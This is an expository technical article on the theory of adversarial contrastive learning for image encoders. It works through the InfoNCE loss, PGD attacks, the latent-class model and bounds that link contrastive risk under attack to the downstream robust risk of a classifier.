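# Theoretical analyses of adversarial contrastive learning

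## Contrastive learning under attack, and what a theory of it must explain

Adversarial contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images so that classifiers later built on it will resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. The network is an encoder $f$ that maps an image to a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the first phase of training, the encoder learns by comparing unlabelled images with one another while an algorithm perturbs some of them to spoil the comparison. In the second phase, a developer uses labelled images to fit a classifier to the features. Often this classifier is linear and the encoder stays frozen, which is called linear probing.

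Robust training needs a lot of data and labels are expensive, so adversarial contrastive learning is attractive because it can train an encoder without labels. It is less clear why the method should work, since the encoder's training doesn't include the attack that will be used against the finished classifier.

### The contrastive loss

Each comparison involves an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ that the method treats as similar to the anchor, and $k$ negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_k^-$ that it treats as dissimilar. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes the anchor and the positive by cropping, recolouring and blurring one image twice. The recolouring matters because two crops of a photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and a network can match them on that alone. The negatives come from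 the other images in the batch, each also processed twice, with no check that they are dissimilar to the anchor. A batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives for every positive pair.

The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named and first applied to speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. With a similarity measure $\mathrm{sim}$, usually the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and a temperature $t$ that sets how sharply differences in similarity count, it is

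$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x^+))/t)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x^+))/t)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(x_i^-))/t)} .
$$

The fraction is a softmax, so this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for picking the positive out of $k+1$ options.

For example, with two negatives and $t=0.5$, an anchor might have similarity 0.8 to its positive, 0.2 to the first negative and −0.4 to the second. Dividing by $t$ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 1.49 and 0.45. The positive therefore has probability 4.95/6.89, or 0.72, and the loss is −ln 0.72, about 0.33. Assigning equal probability to all three would give a loss of ln 3, about 1.10.

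Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives a second form of the loss, $\log(1+\sum_i e^{-v_i/t})$, where the margin $v_i$ is the positive's similarity minus that of negative $i$. Theorists mostly use this form, with plain inner products for similarity, $t=1$ and base-2 logarithms, and write it $\ell(v_1,\dots,v_k)$. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier has the same form, with margins between class scores instead of similarities, and most of the theory relies on this resemblance. The theory leaves out SimCLR's projection head, a small extra network whose output is used to compute the loss and which is discarded before the second phase. Instead, the same features enter both the loss and the classifier.

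### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but which a classifier gets wrong. The attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most a limit $\varepsilon$. Much of the work described here uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

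The leading defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem,

$$
\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the inner maximum is small for a given image, then no permitted perturbation of that image produces a large loss, including perturbations that nobody has thought of yet. This is a stronger promise than resistance to any particular list of attacks. It holds only if the maximum is the true one, and for a deep network nobody can compute the true one exactly.

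Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual approximation. It starts from a random point within the permitted range of the image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has gone beyond $\varepsilon$ back to the limit, and repeats:

$$
x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(s)},y))\big).
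$$

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss a gradient-following attacker can reach, but it doesn't rule out an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss.

### Attacking without labels

Every formula in the last three paragraphs contains the label $y$, but an instance-wise attack doesn't need labels. The attacker runs the same PGD steps to increase the contrastive loss, seeking a $\delta$ that makes $x+\delta$ hard to match with its own positive and easy to mistake for one of the negatives. In the small example above, suppose the perturbation lowers the anchor's similarity to the positive from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises its similarity to the first negative from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability of the positive drops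 to 0.33 and the loss rises from 0.33 to 1.12, slightly above the loss from random guessing.

Three papers from 2020 began the field. In June, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) presented RoCL in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. RoCL generates instance-wise adversarial examples and adds them to the loss as extra positives. In October, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried three approaches in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*: attacking both views of an image, attacking only one, and training on a clean pair alongside an attacked pair. The last worked best, and the name of their method, ACL, later came to stand for the whole field. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) introduced CLAE the same month in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*. Their stated aim was better features for clean images, not robustness, but Zou and Liu (2023) count CLAE among the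 methods that achieve robustness in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

CLAE still helps show how the two kinds of attack differ. Ho and Vasconcelos observed that InfoNCE is the loss of a linear classifier whose weight vectors are features. Each image is its own class, and the weight vector for that class is the feature of the image's other view, divided by $t$. A label-based attacker pushes an image away from a weight vector that summarises a whole category, while an instance-wise attacker pushes it away from the feature of its own other view and towards the features of whichever other images are in the batch. If the anchor and the first negative are both cats, the attack in the example has succeeded, but a classifier that sorts cats from dogs might still label the anchor correctly.

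### The latent-class model

To connect comparisons between images with categories, a theory needs a model of how similar pairs arise. Nearly all the work that proves guarantees for contrastive learning under attack uses the model from *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar et al., 2019, often cited as Saunshi et al.). The model assumes a set $\mathcal{C}$ of latent classes, which the learner never observes. Each class $c$ has its own distribution of images $\mathcal{D}_c$, and a distribution $\rho$ gives the frequency of the classes. A training tuple is then drawn as follows.

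1. Draw a class $c^+$ from $\rho$, and draw the anchor and the positive independently from $\mathcal{D}_{c^+}$.
2. For each of the $k$ negatives, draw a fresh class $c_i^-$ from $\rho$, and draw the negative from that class.

The downstream task selects $k+1$ distinct classes from the same set $\mathcal{C}$ and draws labelled images from the same distributions $\mathcal{D}_c$. Without that overlap, the unlabelled comparisons might carry no information about the labels. The negatives are independent of the anchor and positive, but the anchor and positive depend on each other through their common class. This dependence is the encoder's only source of information about the classes, and *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) identifies it as crucial.

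The model comes with a simple classifier. For each class, average the features of all its images, $\mu_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[f(x)]$, and use the averages as the weight vectors of a linear classifier, so that an image goes to the class with the largest $f(x)^\top\mu_c$. This is the mean classifier. It suits the theory because a positive is a random draw from the anchor's class, and its feature is thus a noisy stand-in for $\mu_{c^+}$. It also does well in practice. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, Arora and colleagues compared it with a trained linear classifier on the same unsupervised features. The trained one reached 93.2% on two-way tasks and 80.9% on five-way tasks, and the mean classifier 92.0% and 79.4%. (They drew positives from the same labelled class in order to match their model, so the experiment supports the classifier more than it supports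 the assumption about positives.)

That assumption is the model's main weakness, because in SimCLR and its adversarial variants the anchor and the positive are two versions of one photograph, whereas the model treats them as two independent photographs of, say, dogs. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) estimates the dependence with a pretrained encoder and concludes that independence within a class is unrealistic. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption on the grounds that the latent classes may be very fine, such as a specific type of car, in which case two views of one car do look much like two draws from the class. But downstream classes must be latent classes, so the guarantee then covers only telling types of car apart, and separating cars from aeroplanes needs a further step. Researchers still use the model. *Revisiting Theory of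 Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends it to downstream data that differ from the training data, by adding a term for the mismatch.

Nothing in step 2 stops a negative from having the anchor's class. When it does, it is a false negative, and the loss pushes apart two images that the downstream classifier will need to keep together. The chance of this for a single negative is the collision probability

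$$
\tau=\Pr_{c,c'\sim\rho}[c=c']=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\rho(c)^2 .
$$

With ten equally common classes, $\tau$ is 0.1. It is larger when some classes are more common than others. Three classes with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.38, compared with 0.33 for three equally common ones. $\tau$ is the probability that a single negative is false. With ten equally common classes and ten negatives, the probability of at least one false negative is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512, which gives each anchor 1,022 negatives, about a hundred of them from its own class.

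More negatives also help by bringing more of the other classes into each comparison. *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between coverage and collision. It attributes the poor accuracy at very large $k$ mainly to collisions, but acknowledges that unstable optimisation may account for a mild decline. Arora and colleagues likewise found that extra negatives stop helping after a point. These results all concern training without adversarial attacks.

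### Why robustness in the second phase needs an argument

The two phases minimise, and are exposed to, two different quantities. The adversarial contrastive risk is the expected contrastive loss when an attacker perturbs the anchor (in some versions, the positive) in the worst permitted way:

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\{f(x+\delta)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x_i^-))\}_{i=1}^{k}\big)\Big].
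$$

The downstream robust risk is the expected loss of a classifier with weight vectors $w_y$ when the attacker knows the labels:

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\{f(x+\delta)^\top(w_y-w_{y'})\}_{y'\neq y}\big)\Big].
$$

The two expressions differ only in what multiplies the attacked feature. In the first, it is multiplied by the features of other pictures, and in the second, by weight vectors that did not exist when the encoder was trained. Conclusions about one therefore do not automatically apply to the other. Suppose all features have length 1 and a perturbation moves a feature by a distance of 0.02. Its similarity to any other feature can then change by at most 0.02, so the contrastive loss barely changes. A linear classifier whose weight vectors have length 100 can turn the same movement into a change of 2 in a class score, which may well alter the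 decision. The mean classifier cannot do this, since an average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, but a freely fitted linear classifier has no such limit on its weights.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) called this difficulty cross-task robustness transferability in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* They argued that networks easily lose robustness between pretraining and finetuning because the tasks do not match, and that RoCL and ACL had relied heavily on adversarial training during finetuning. Kim and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$ partly support this argument. The first three rows of the table are linear probes on frozen encoders.

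| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, probe trained on clean images | 91.25% | 0.63% |
| RoCL, probe trained on clean images | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| RoCL, probe trained on attacked images | 80.43% | 47.69% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% |

The second row is the result that a theory needs to explain. Neither the encoder nor the classifier was trained on label-based attacks, yet together they classify two in five images correctly under such an attack, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for SimCLR. The third row shows that changing the classifier can add another seven points. The ACL results are weaker evidence about the encoder itself, because Jiang and colleagues then retrained the whole network on attacked, labelled images. Still, their pretraining raised robust accuracy to 52.82%, from 49.36% with a random start. With labels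 for only 1% of the images, it raised the robust accuracy of a semi-supervised method from 30.46% to 50.67%.

Some label-free attacks also work poorly in the first phase. When Kim and colleagues attacked cosine similarity alone instead of the contrastive loss, robust accuracy was 9.30%, whereas attacking mean squared error gave 40.12%. The transfer therefore isn't adequately explained by saying that the encoder has learned to ignore small perturbations in general.

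Zou and Liu remarked that the early evidence was all empirical. A theory must first establish whether a low adversarial contrastive risk guarantees a low downstream robust risk, and for which classifiers. Zou and Liu proved one such bound, for the mean classifier. Second, it must establish how much data this takes, because the encoder minimises its loss on $n$ training tuples but the guarantee has to hold for images outside them, where the attacker can search for new perturbations. Third, it must explain how false negatives affect robustness when an attacker exploits the same comparisons. This question is close to the problem that Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) call identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, where an attacked positive resembles some other image and pulls the anchor towards it.

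## Why a low contrastive risk under attack limits downstream robust risk

The mean classifier links the two phases of training. Since the feature of a positive is a noisy estimate of a class mean, training against positives and negatives is a noisy version of training the mean classifier. Zou and Liu formalized this resemblance in a theorem about attacked inputs by adapting Arora and colleagues' proof for clean inputs. Most of the steps carry over easily because they hold for each perturbed image separately.

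### The risks in the theorem

Start with one negative per anchor. The latent-class model supplies two classes $c^+$ and $c^-$, an anchor $x$ and a positive $x^+$ from $c^+$, and a negative $x^-$ from $c^-$. The attacker perturbs the anchor and leaves the other two images alone. Zou and Liu define the adversarial contrastive risk as

$$
R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c^+,c^-}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x^+,x^-}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big].
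$$

The maximum stands outside the inner average, so the attacker knows the two classes but must choose a single $\delta$ to use against every positive and negative that those classes might produce. Moving the maximum inside gives what they call the surrogate risk:

$$
R_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c^+,c^-}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^+,x^-}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big].
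$$

Now the attacker sees the actual positive and negative before choosing. Training minimises this second quantity, because PGD attacks one tuple at a time.

The surrogate is never smaller than the original, since extra information cannot hurt an attacker. Suppose there are two possible perturbations. The first produces a loss of 1.2 against half of the positives and 0.4 against the other half, and the second does the reverse. An attacker who sees the positive can always get 1.2, while one who must choose without seeing it averages 0.8.

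Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, object that Zou and Liu's surrogate may overestimate the original adversarial loss, and they present their own analysis as working with the original risk directly. But the risk they define also has the maximum inside the expectation, which makes it the same quantity as the surrogate, so both analyses share the overestimate.

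The downstream side needs a task. Draw two distinct classes from $\rho$, take labelled images from each equally often, and fit the best linear classifier to the frozen encoder's features. Averaging over all such tasks gives the downstream robust risk,

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c_1\neq c_2}\Big[\inf_{W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^\top(w_y-w_{y'})\big)\Big],
$$

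where $y'$ is the wrong class. Every task has its own linear classifier $W$, but they all use the same encoder. Write $R^{\mu}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$ for the same average with the class means $\mu_c$ as weight vectors.

### The proof with one negative

The mean classifier is a linear classifier, so the best linear classifier does at least as well. Hence $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R^{\mu}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$, and it is enough to bound the mean classifier's robust risk.

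The main step uses the convexity of $\ell$. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average, which is Jensen's inequality. Fix the two classes, the anchor and a perturbation $\delta$, and average over the positive and the negative:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x^+,x^-}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\;\ge\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big).
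$$

The right-hand side is the mean classifier's loss on the attacked image. The inequality holds for every $\delta$, so it also holds between the two maxima. Averaging over anchors and classes then gives

$$
R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c^+,c^-}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)\Big].
$$

With probability $\tau$ the two classes are the same. The difference of means is then zero, and the loss is $\ell(0)$ whatever the attacker does. In the remaining cases the classes form a random two-way task, and the average is the mean classifier's robust risk. So

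$$
R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)\;\ge\;(1-\tau)\,R^{\mu}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)+\tau\,\ell(0).
$$

Replacing $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ by the larger $R_{\mathrm{sur}}$ and rearranging completes the argument:

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;R^{\mu}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}.
$$

In the third step, swapping the roles of $c^+$ and $c^-$ shows that each class of a pair supplies the anchor half the time, so the average matches a task in which the two classes are equally common. Arora and colleagues explicitly assume equal class frequencies for their main theorems. Zou and Liu allow any class frequencies in the task, but their symmetry argument is exact only when the frequencies are equal. If 90% of the labelled images come from one class, the robust risk can be up to 1.8 times the bound.

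The inequality so far concerns the whole distribution of images, but a learner has only $n$ tuples. Let $\hat f$ be the encoder in the chosen family $\mathcal{F}$ that minimises the average surrogate loss on those tuples. With high probability, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)+G_n}{1-\tau},
$$

where the sampling term $G_n$ grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks as $n$ increases. (Wen and colleagues, and Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds with Logarithmic Negative-Sample Dependence for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, bound this kind of term more tightly.) If the family contains even one encoder with a low surrogate risk, then enough data will lead the learner to an encoder with a low downstream robust risk.

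To get a low surrogate risk, an encoder must separate the classes as well as resist the attack. For example, no perturbation can move the features of an encoder that maps every image to the same vector, but its margins are all zero, so its surrogate risk is $\ell(0)$. The bound is then also $\ell(0)$ for every value of $\tau$, which matches the risk of a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart.

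### The bound in numbers

The base-2 logistic loss, $\ell(v)=\log_2(1+e^{-v})$, equals 1 at a margin of zero and is larger at negative margins. If an attacker can get an image misclassified, some permitted perturbation brings its margin to zero or below, so its worst-case loss is at least 1. The share of such images therefore cannot exceed the average worst-case loss, which is the robust risk. Any upper bound on the robust risk is also an upper bound on the robust error rate.

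If there are ten equally common classes, then $\tau=0.1$, and a surrogate risk of 0.4 gives a bound of $(0.4-0.1)/0.9=0.333$. Averaged over pairs of classes, an attacker can fool the classifier on at most a third of the images, whereas random guessing would get half of them wrong.

A surrogate risk of 0.4 is not always possible. The inner products between ten vectors of length 1 average at least $-1/9$, so the average margin between different classes is at most $10/9$ and the average loss on them is at least 0.41. The surrogate risk is then at least 0.47 even without an attack. Reaching 0.4 requires longer features or, equivalently, a temperature below 1.

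To isolate the effect of $\tau$, split the surrogate risk into the average loss $S_{\neq}$ on tuples whose negative comes from another class and the average loss $S_{=}$ on tuples with a false negative. Since $R_{\mathrm{sur}}=(1-\tau)S_{\neq}+\tau S_{=}$, the bound becomes

$$
S_{\neq}+\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\big(S_{=}-\ell(0)\big).
$$

$S_{=}$ is at least $\ell(0)$ by the same convexity argument. We fix the two losses at $S_{\neq}=0.3$ and $S_{=}=1.3$ and vary only the classes.

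| Latent classes | $\tau$ | Surrogate risk | Bound on robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally common | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.303 |
| 10, equally common | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.333 |
| 3, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.484 |
| 2, equally common | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.600 |

With two classes, the bound is worse than guessing. The bound also amplifies errors in the surrogate risk. Adding 0.1 to that risk adds 0.11 to the bound with ten classes and 0.2 with two. A surrogate risk of 0.4 is impossible with two classes, because the false negatives alone contribute at least $\tau\ell(0)=0.5$.

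This deterioration comes from the bound, not the encoder. Restricting the proof to tuples with a true negative shows that the robust risk is at most 0.3 in every row. The excess over 0.3 comes from not knowing which negatives are false. In the clean case, Arora and colleagues show that $S_{=}-1$ is at most a constant times a measure of how widely features spread within a class, so the excess is small when the classes are compact. False negatives may also harm robustness itself by changing which encoder training finds, but the factor $1/(1-\tau)$ doesn't measure that effect.

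### Why the converse fails

A good encoder for the downstream task can have a high contrastive risk, in which case training will not select it. Arora and colleagues constructed such cases for clean inputs, which are the special case $\varepsilon=0$. For example, suppose two equally common classes have one image each, and an encoder maps the images to $(1,3)$ and $(-1,6)$. The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but the contrastive loss uses whole inner products, which the second coordinate dominates. An anchor from the first class has a margin of $-7$ and a loss of 10.1, while an anchor from the second class has a margin of 20 and almost no loss. Including collisions, which each have a loss of 1, the contrastive risk is about 3.0. An encoder that maps both images to the origin has a risk of only 1, so minimizing the contrastive risk would favor it even though it cannot separate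 the classes.

The mean classifier fails on this example too, but even when an encoder has a good mean classifier, the learner may not select it. In Arora and colleagues' other example, which has two images per class, the mean classifier makes no errors. The learner still selects the constant encoder, because the features spread too widely within each class and tuples with a false negative incur a very high loss. A high surrogate risk is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks robustness.

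### Averaging several positives and negatives

The proof loses most when it replaces single images by class means. Averaging over several images before computing the loss reduces this gap. In the block version, each anchor comes with $b$ positives from its own class and $b$ negatives that all come from one other draw of a class, and the loss is

$$
R_{\mathrm{block}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell\Big(f(x+\delta)^\top\Big(\tfrac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}f(x_i^+)-\tfrac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}f(x_i^-)\Big)\Big)\Big].
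$$

Zou and Liu prove that

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\mathrm{block}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}\;\le\;\frac{R_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}.
$$

Suppose an attacked anchor has a margin of 2 against one positive–negative pair and $-1$ against another. The separate losses are 0.18 and 1.89, which average 1.04. The average margin is 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.68. The attacker is also more constrained, because it must use one perturbation for the whole block instead of choosing one for each pair. As $b$ grows, the averages of the positive and negative representations approach the class means, and the block bound approaches the mean classifier's robust risk.

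Text comes in natural blocks, such as the sentences of a paragraph, but blocks are hard to find among unlabelled photographs because nothing marks which ones show the same kind of object. Arora and colleagues built theirs from labelled classes. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 88.1% with blocks of two to 89.6% with blocks of five, but only to 89.7% with blocks of ten. Zou and Liu found that larger blocks also improved robust accuracy in a small network. The theorem compares only the risks on the whole distribution, so it doesn't establish whether blocks also reduce the sampling term. Arora and colleagues had already set that question aside for the clean version.

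### Many negatives

Practical training uses hundreds of negatives per anchor, which makes the bound much weaker. Using $k$ negatives also changes the tasks. Each task now consists of the distinct classes in a draw of $c^+$ and $k$ negative classes from $\rho$, conditioned on none of the negative classes equaling $c^+$, so it has between two and $k+1$ classes.

Zou and Liu add an assumption about the loss. Whenever two groups of margins $I_1$ and $I_2$ together cover all $k$ margins,

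$$
\ell(v_{I_1})\;\le\;\ell(v_1,\dots,v_k)\;\le\;\ell(v_{I_1})+\ell(v_{I_2}).
$$

In words, dropping negatives never raises the loss, and when the negatives are split into two groups, the loss on all of them is at most the sum of the losses on the two groups. The logistic and hinge losses both satisfy this. The proof needs only the left inequality. If no negative shares the anchor's class, the proof uses it to drop repeated classes, so that each class of the task appears once. If $m$ negatives share the anchor's class, the proof drops all the others. After the proof replaces samples with class means, the remaining $m$ margins are all zero, so the loss is $\log_2(1+m)$.

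For a finite set of classes that all have positive probability, the result is

$$
R_{\mathrm{rob}}^{(k)}(\hat f)\;\le\;\alpha\,\big(R_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)+G_n\big)-\beta,
$$

$$
\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\tau_k}\,\max_{T}\frac{p_{\max}(T)}{\rho^+_{\min}(T)},
\qquad
\beta=\alpha\,\tau_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2(1+m)\mid m\ge1\big],
$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rob}}^{(k)}$ is the robust risk averaged over the new tasks and $\tau_k$ is the probability that at least one of the $k$ negatives is false.

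The ratio in $\alpha$ corrects for a mismatch in class frequencies. Its numerator is the share of the most common class among the labelled images of task $T$. Its denominator is the smallest probability with which any class in $T$ supplies the anchor, among training draws that produce exactly the classes in $T$. The two can differ a lot. Suppose $k=2$ and $T$ has two classes, with frequencies 0.5 and 0.2. For the common class to supply the anchor, both negatives must come from the rare one, which happens in only 29% of the relevant draws. If the labelled images keep the natural proportions, the common class makes up 71% of them, and the ratio is 2.5. The maximum is taken over all possible tasks, so a single badly matched task sets the factor for the whole bound.

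When all classes are equally common in both phases, the ratio is 1 and only $1/(1-\tau_k)$ remains. For ten classes this is $1/0.9^k$, which is about 1.1 for one negative, 2.9 for ten and 38,000 for a hundred. With the 1,022 negatives that Jiang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it exceeds $10^{46}$.

Even after subtracting $\beta$, the bound is useful only over a narrow range of surrogate risks. With ten classes and ten negatives, the false negatives force the surrogate risk to be at least 0.84, and the bound falls below 1 only if the surrogate risk is under 1.19. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has a surrogate risk of $\log_2 11$, or about 3.46.

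Classifying among $k+1$ different classes multiplies the bound by a further factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that all the classes in a draw are distinct. Researchers usually report robust accuracy for full ten-way classification on CIFAR-10, where $k$ is 9 and $p$ is about 0.0009, so the bound grows by another factor of more than a thousand.

### Attacks, maxima and averages

The theorem covers an attack on the anchor only, but in practice the attack is often broader. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, write the usual training loss with a separate perturbation on the anchor, the positive and every negative. An attacker who may perturb everything can also choose to perturb the anchor alone, so the risk under the broader attack is at least as large as $R_{\mathrm{sur}}$ and can replace it in the bound,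 which becomes looser but still holds. The proof doesn't cover an attack on the positive alone, because the perturbed feature then multiplies only the anchor's feature and never a negative's, whereas a test image's perturbed feature multiplies the weight vectors of both the right class and the wrong one.

The theorem also assumes exact maxima, which PGD may not find, so a surrogate risk measured with PGD may be too low. Putting the measured value into the formula therefore gives only an estimate of the bound, which is not guaranteed to hold.

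A low average risk over tasks can hide high risk on particular tasks. Ten equally common classes form 45 pairs. If their average robust risk is at most 0.333, the 45 risks add up to at most 15, so the attacker could still defeat the classifier on every image in up to 15 of the pairs. Cats and dogs could be one of those pairs, so the average offers little assurance to someone who needs to separate them. A good average over pairs also doesn't guarantee good ten-way classification, where an image has nine wrong classes to avoid. Adding up the nine pairwise error rates gives a bound of 3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

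### What depends on independent positives

The convexity step assumes that the positive is drawn independently from the anchor's class. The average of $f(x^+)$ equals $\mu_{c^+}$ only if the anchor provides no information about the positive beyond their shared class.

With two augmentations of one photograph, the average of $f(x^+)$ is the mean feature $\mu(x)$ of that photograph's own crops and recolourings. Jensen's inequality still applies, but it now bounds a loss in which $\mu(x)$ replaces the class mean. A low loss means that an attacked photograph of a dog still resembles other crops of itself more than it resembles other images, though it may not resemble other dogs. Ho and Vasconcelos depart further from the assumption than most, since their loss compares a view with an attacked copy of that same view.

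*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* shows that, even without an attack, an encoder can minimize InfoNCE and still have downstream accuracy close to chance. In its example, the encoder gives all views of a photograph the same feature but scatters the features of different photographs at random over a sphere. Positives match perfectly and negatives are spread as widely as possible, but the features contain no information about the classes. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If no two photographs can produce the same view, shuffling the features among the photographs leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, and some shuffles mix the classes together. Neither construction is possible when positives are independent draws from the same class, because matching them would pull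 the whole class together.

### Augmentation overlap

Real encoders trained on augmented photographs do group images by class, so the theory needs a different assumption in place of independence. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) proposes that augmentations of different photographs coincide, an idea that *An Augmentation Overlap Theory* develops further. For example, close crops of two cars may both show little more than a tyre. Training pulls each car's feature towards that of its tyre crop, and since the crops look alike, the two cars' features end up close together. Formally, two photographs share an edge if they have an augmentation in common. Any two photographs of cars must be connected by a path, though not necessarily by a single edge.

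The 2025 theorem assumes that every class forms a connected graph in this sense. Let $D$ be the largest radius of these graphs, $\eta$ the largest distance between the features of two views of one photograph, and $a$ the probability that two such views have different labels. For features of length 1 and equally common classes,

$$
L_{\mathrm{mean}}(f)\;\le\;L_{\mathrm{con}}(f)+2D\eta+4\sqrt{a}+\frac{e}{\sqrt{k}} .
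$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is InfoNCE and $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ is the mean classifier's cross-entropy. Both average the terms in the denominator instead of summing them, so the number of terms doesn't affect the scale. This version of InfoNCE also leaves the positive out of the denominator. The term $2D\eta$ appears because each edge along a path in the graph adds a small distance between features, and these distances add up.

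The error terms are not necessarily small. If one pair of views in a hundred differs in label, $4\sqrt{a}$ is 0.4, on a scale where a constant encoder scores 0 and no encoder can score below $-2$.

However, this bound does not contain the factor $1/(1-\tau_k)$, and it tightens as the number of negatives grows. The theorem treats the negatives as a random sample of class means. The denominator of the mean classifier's loss includes every class, even the correct one, so a negative from the anchor's own class belongs in the sample. The earlier bound therefore blew up because of how it was proved, at least for clean inputs.

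Nobody appears to have published a version of the overlap theorem for attacked inputs. The algebra looks manageable if only the anchor is attacked. When features have length 1, replacing $\mu(x)$ by the class mean changes any attacked inner product by at most the distance between the two averages. That distance depends only on clean features, so overlap could limit it as before. The argument for the negatives also holds for each perturbed anchor, and it still holds after taking the maximum.

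It is less clear whether such a bound could be small, because the augmentations that create overlap within classes also bring different classes closer together. If two images from different classes differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel, some third image lies within $\varepsilon$ of both, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. With the mild crops and flips of supervised training, CIFAR-10 images from different classes stay further apart than this at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Luo and colleagues found that the stronger augmentations of contrastive learning reduce the smallest distance between classes almost to zero, possibly because some crops are entirely black or white. The smallest distance describes only the closest pair of images, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

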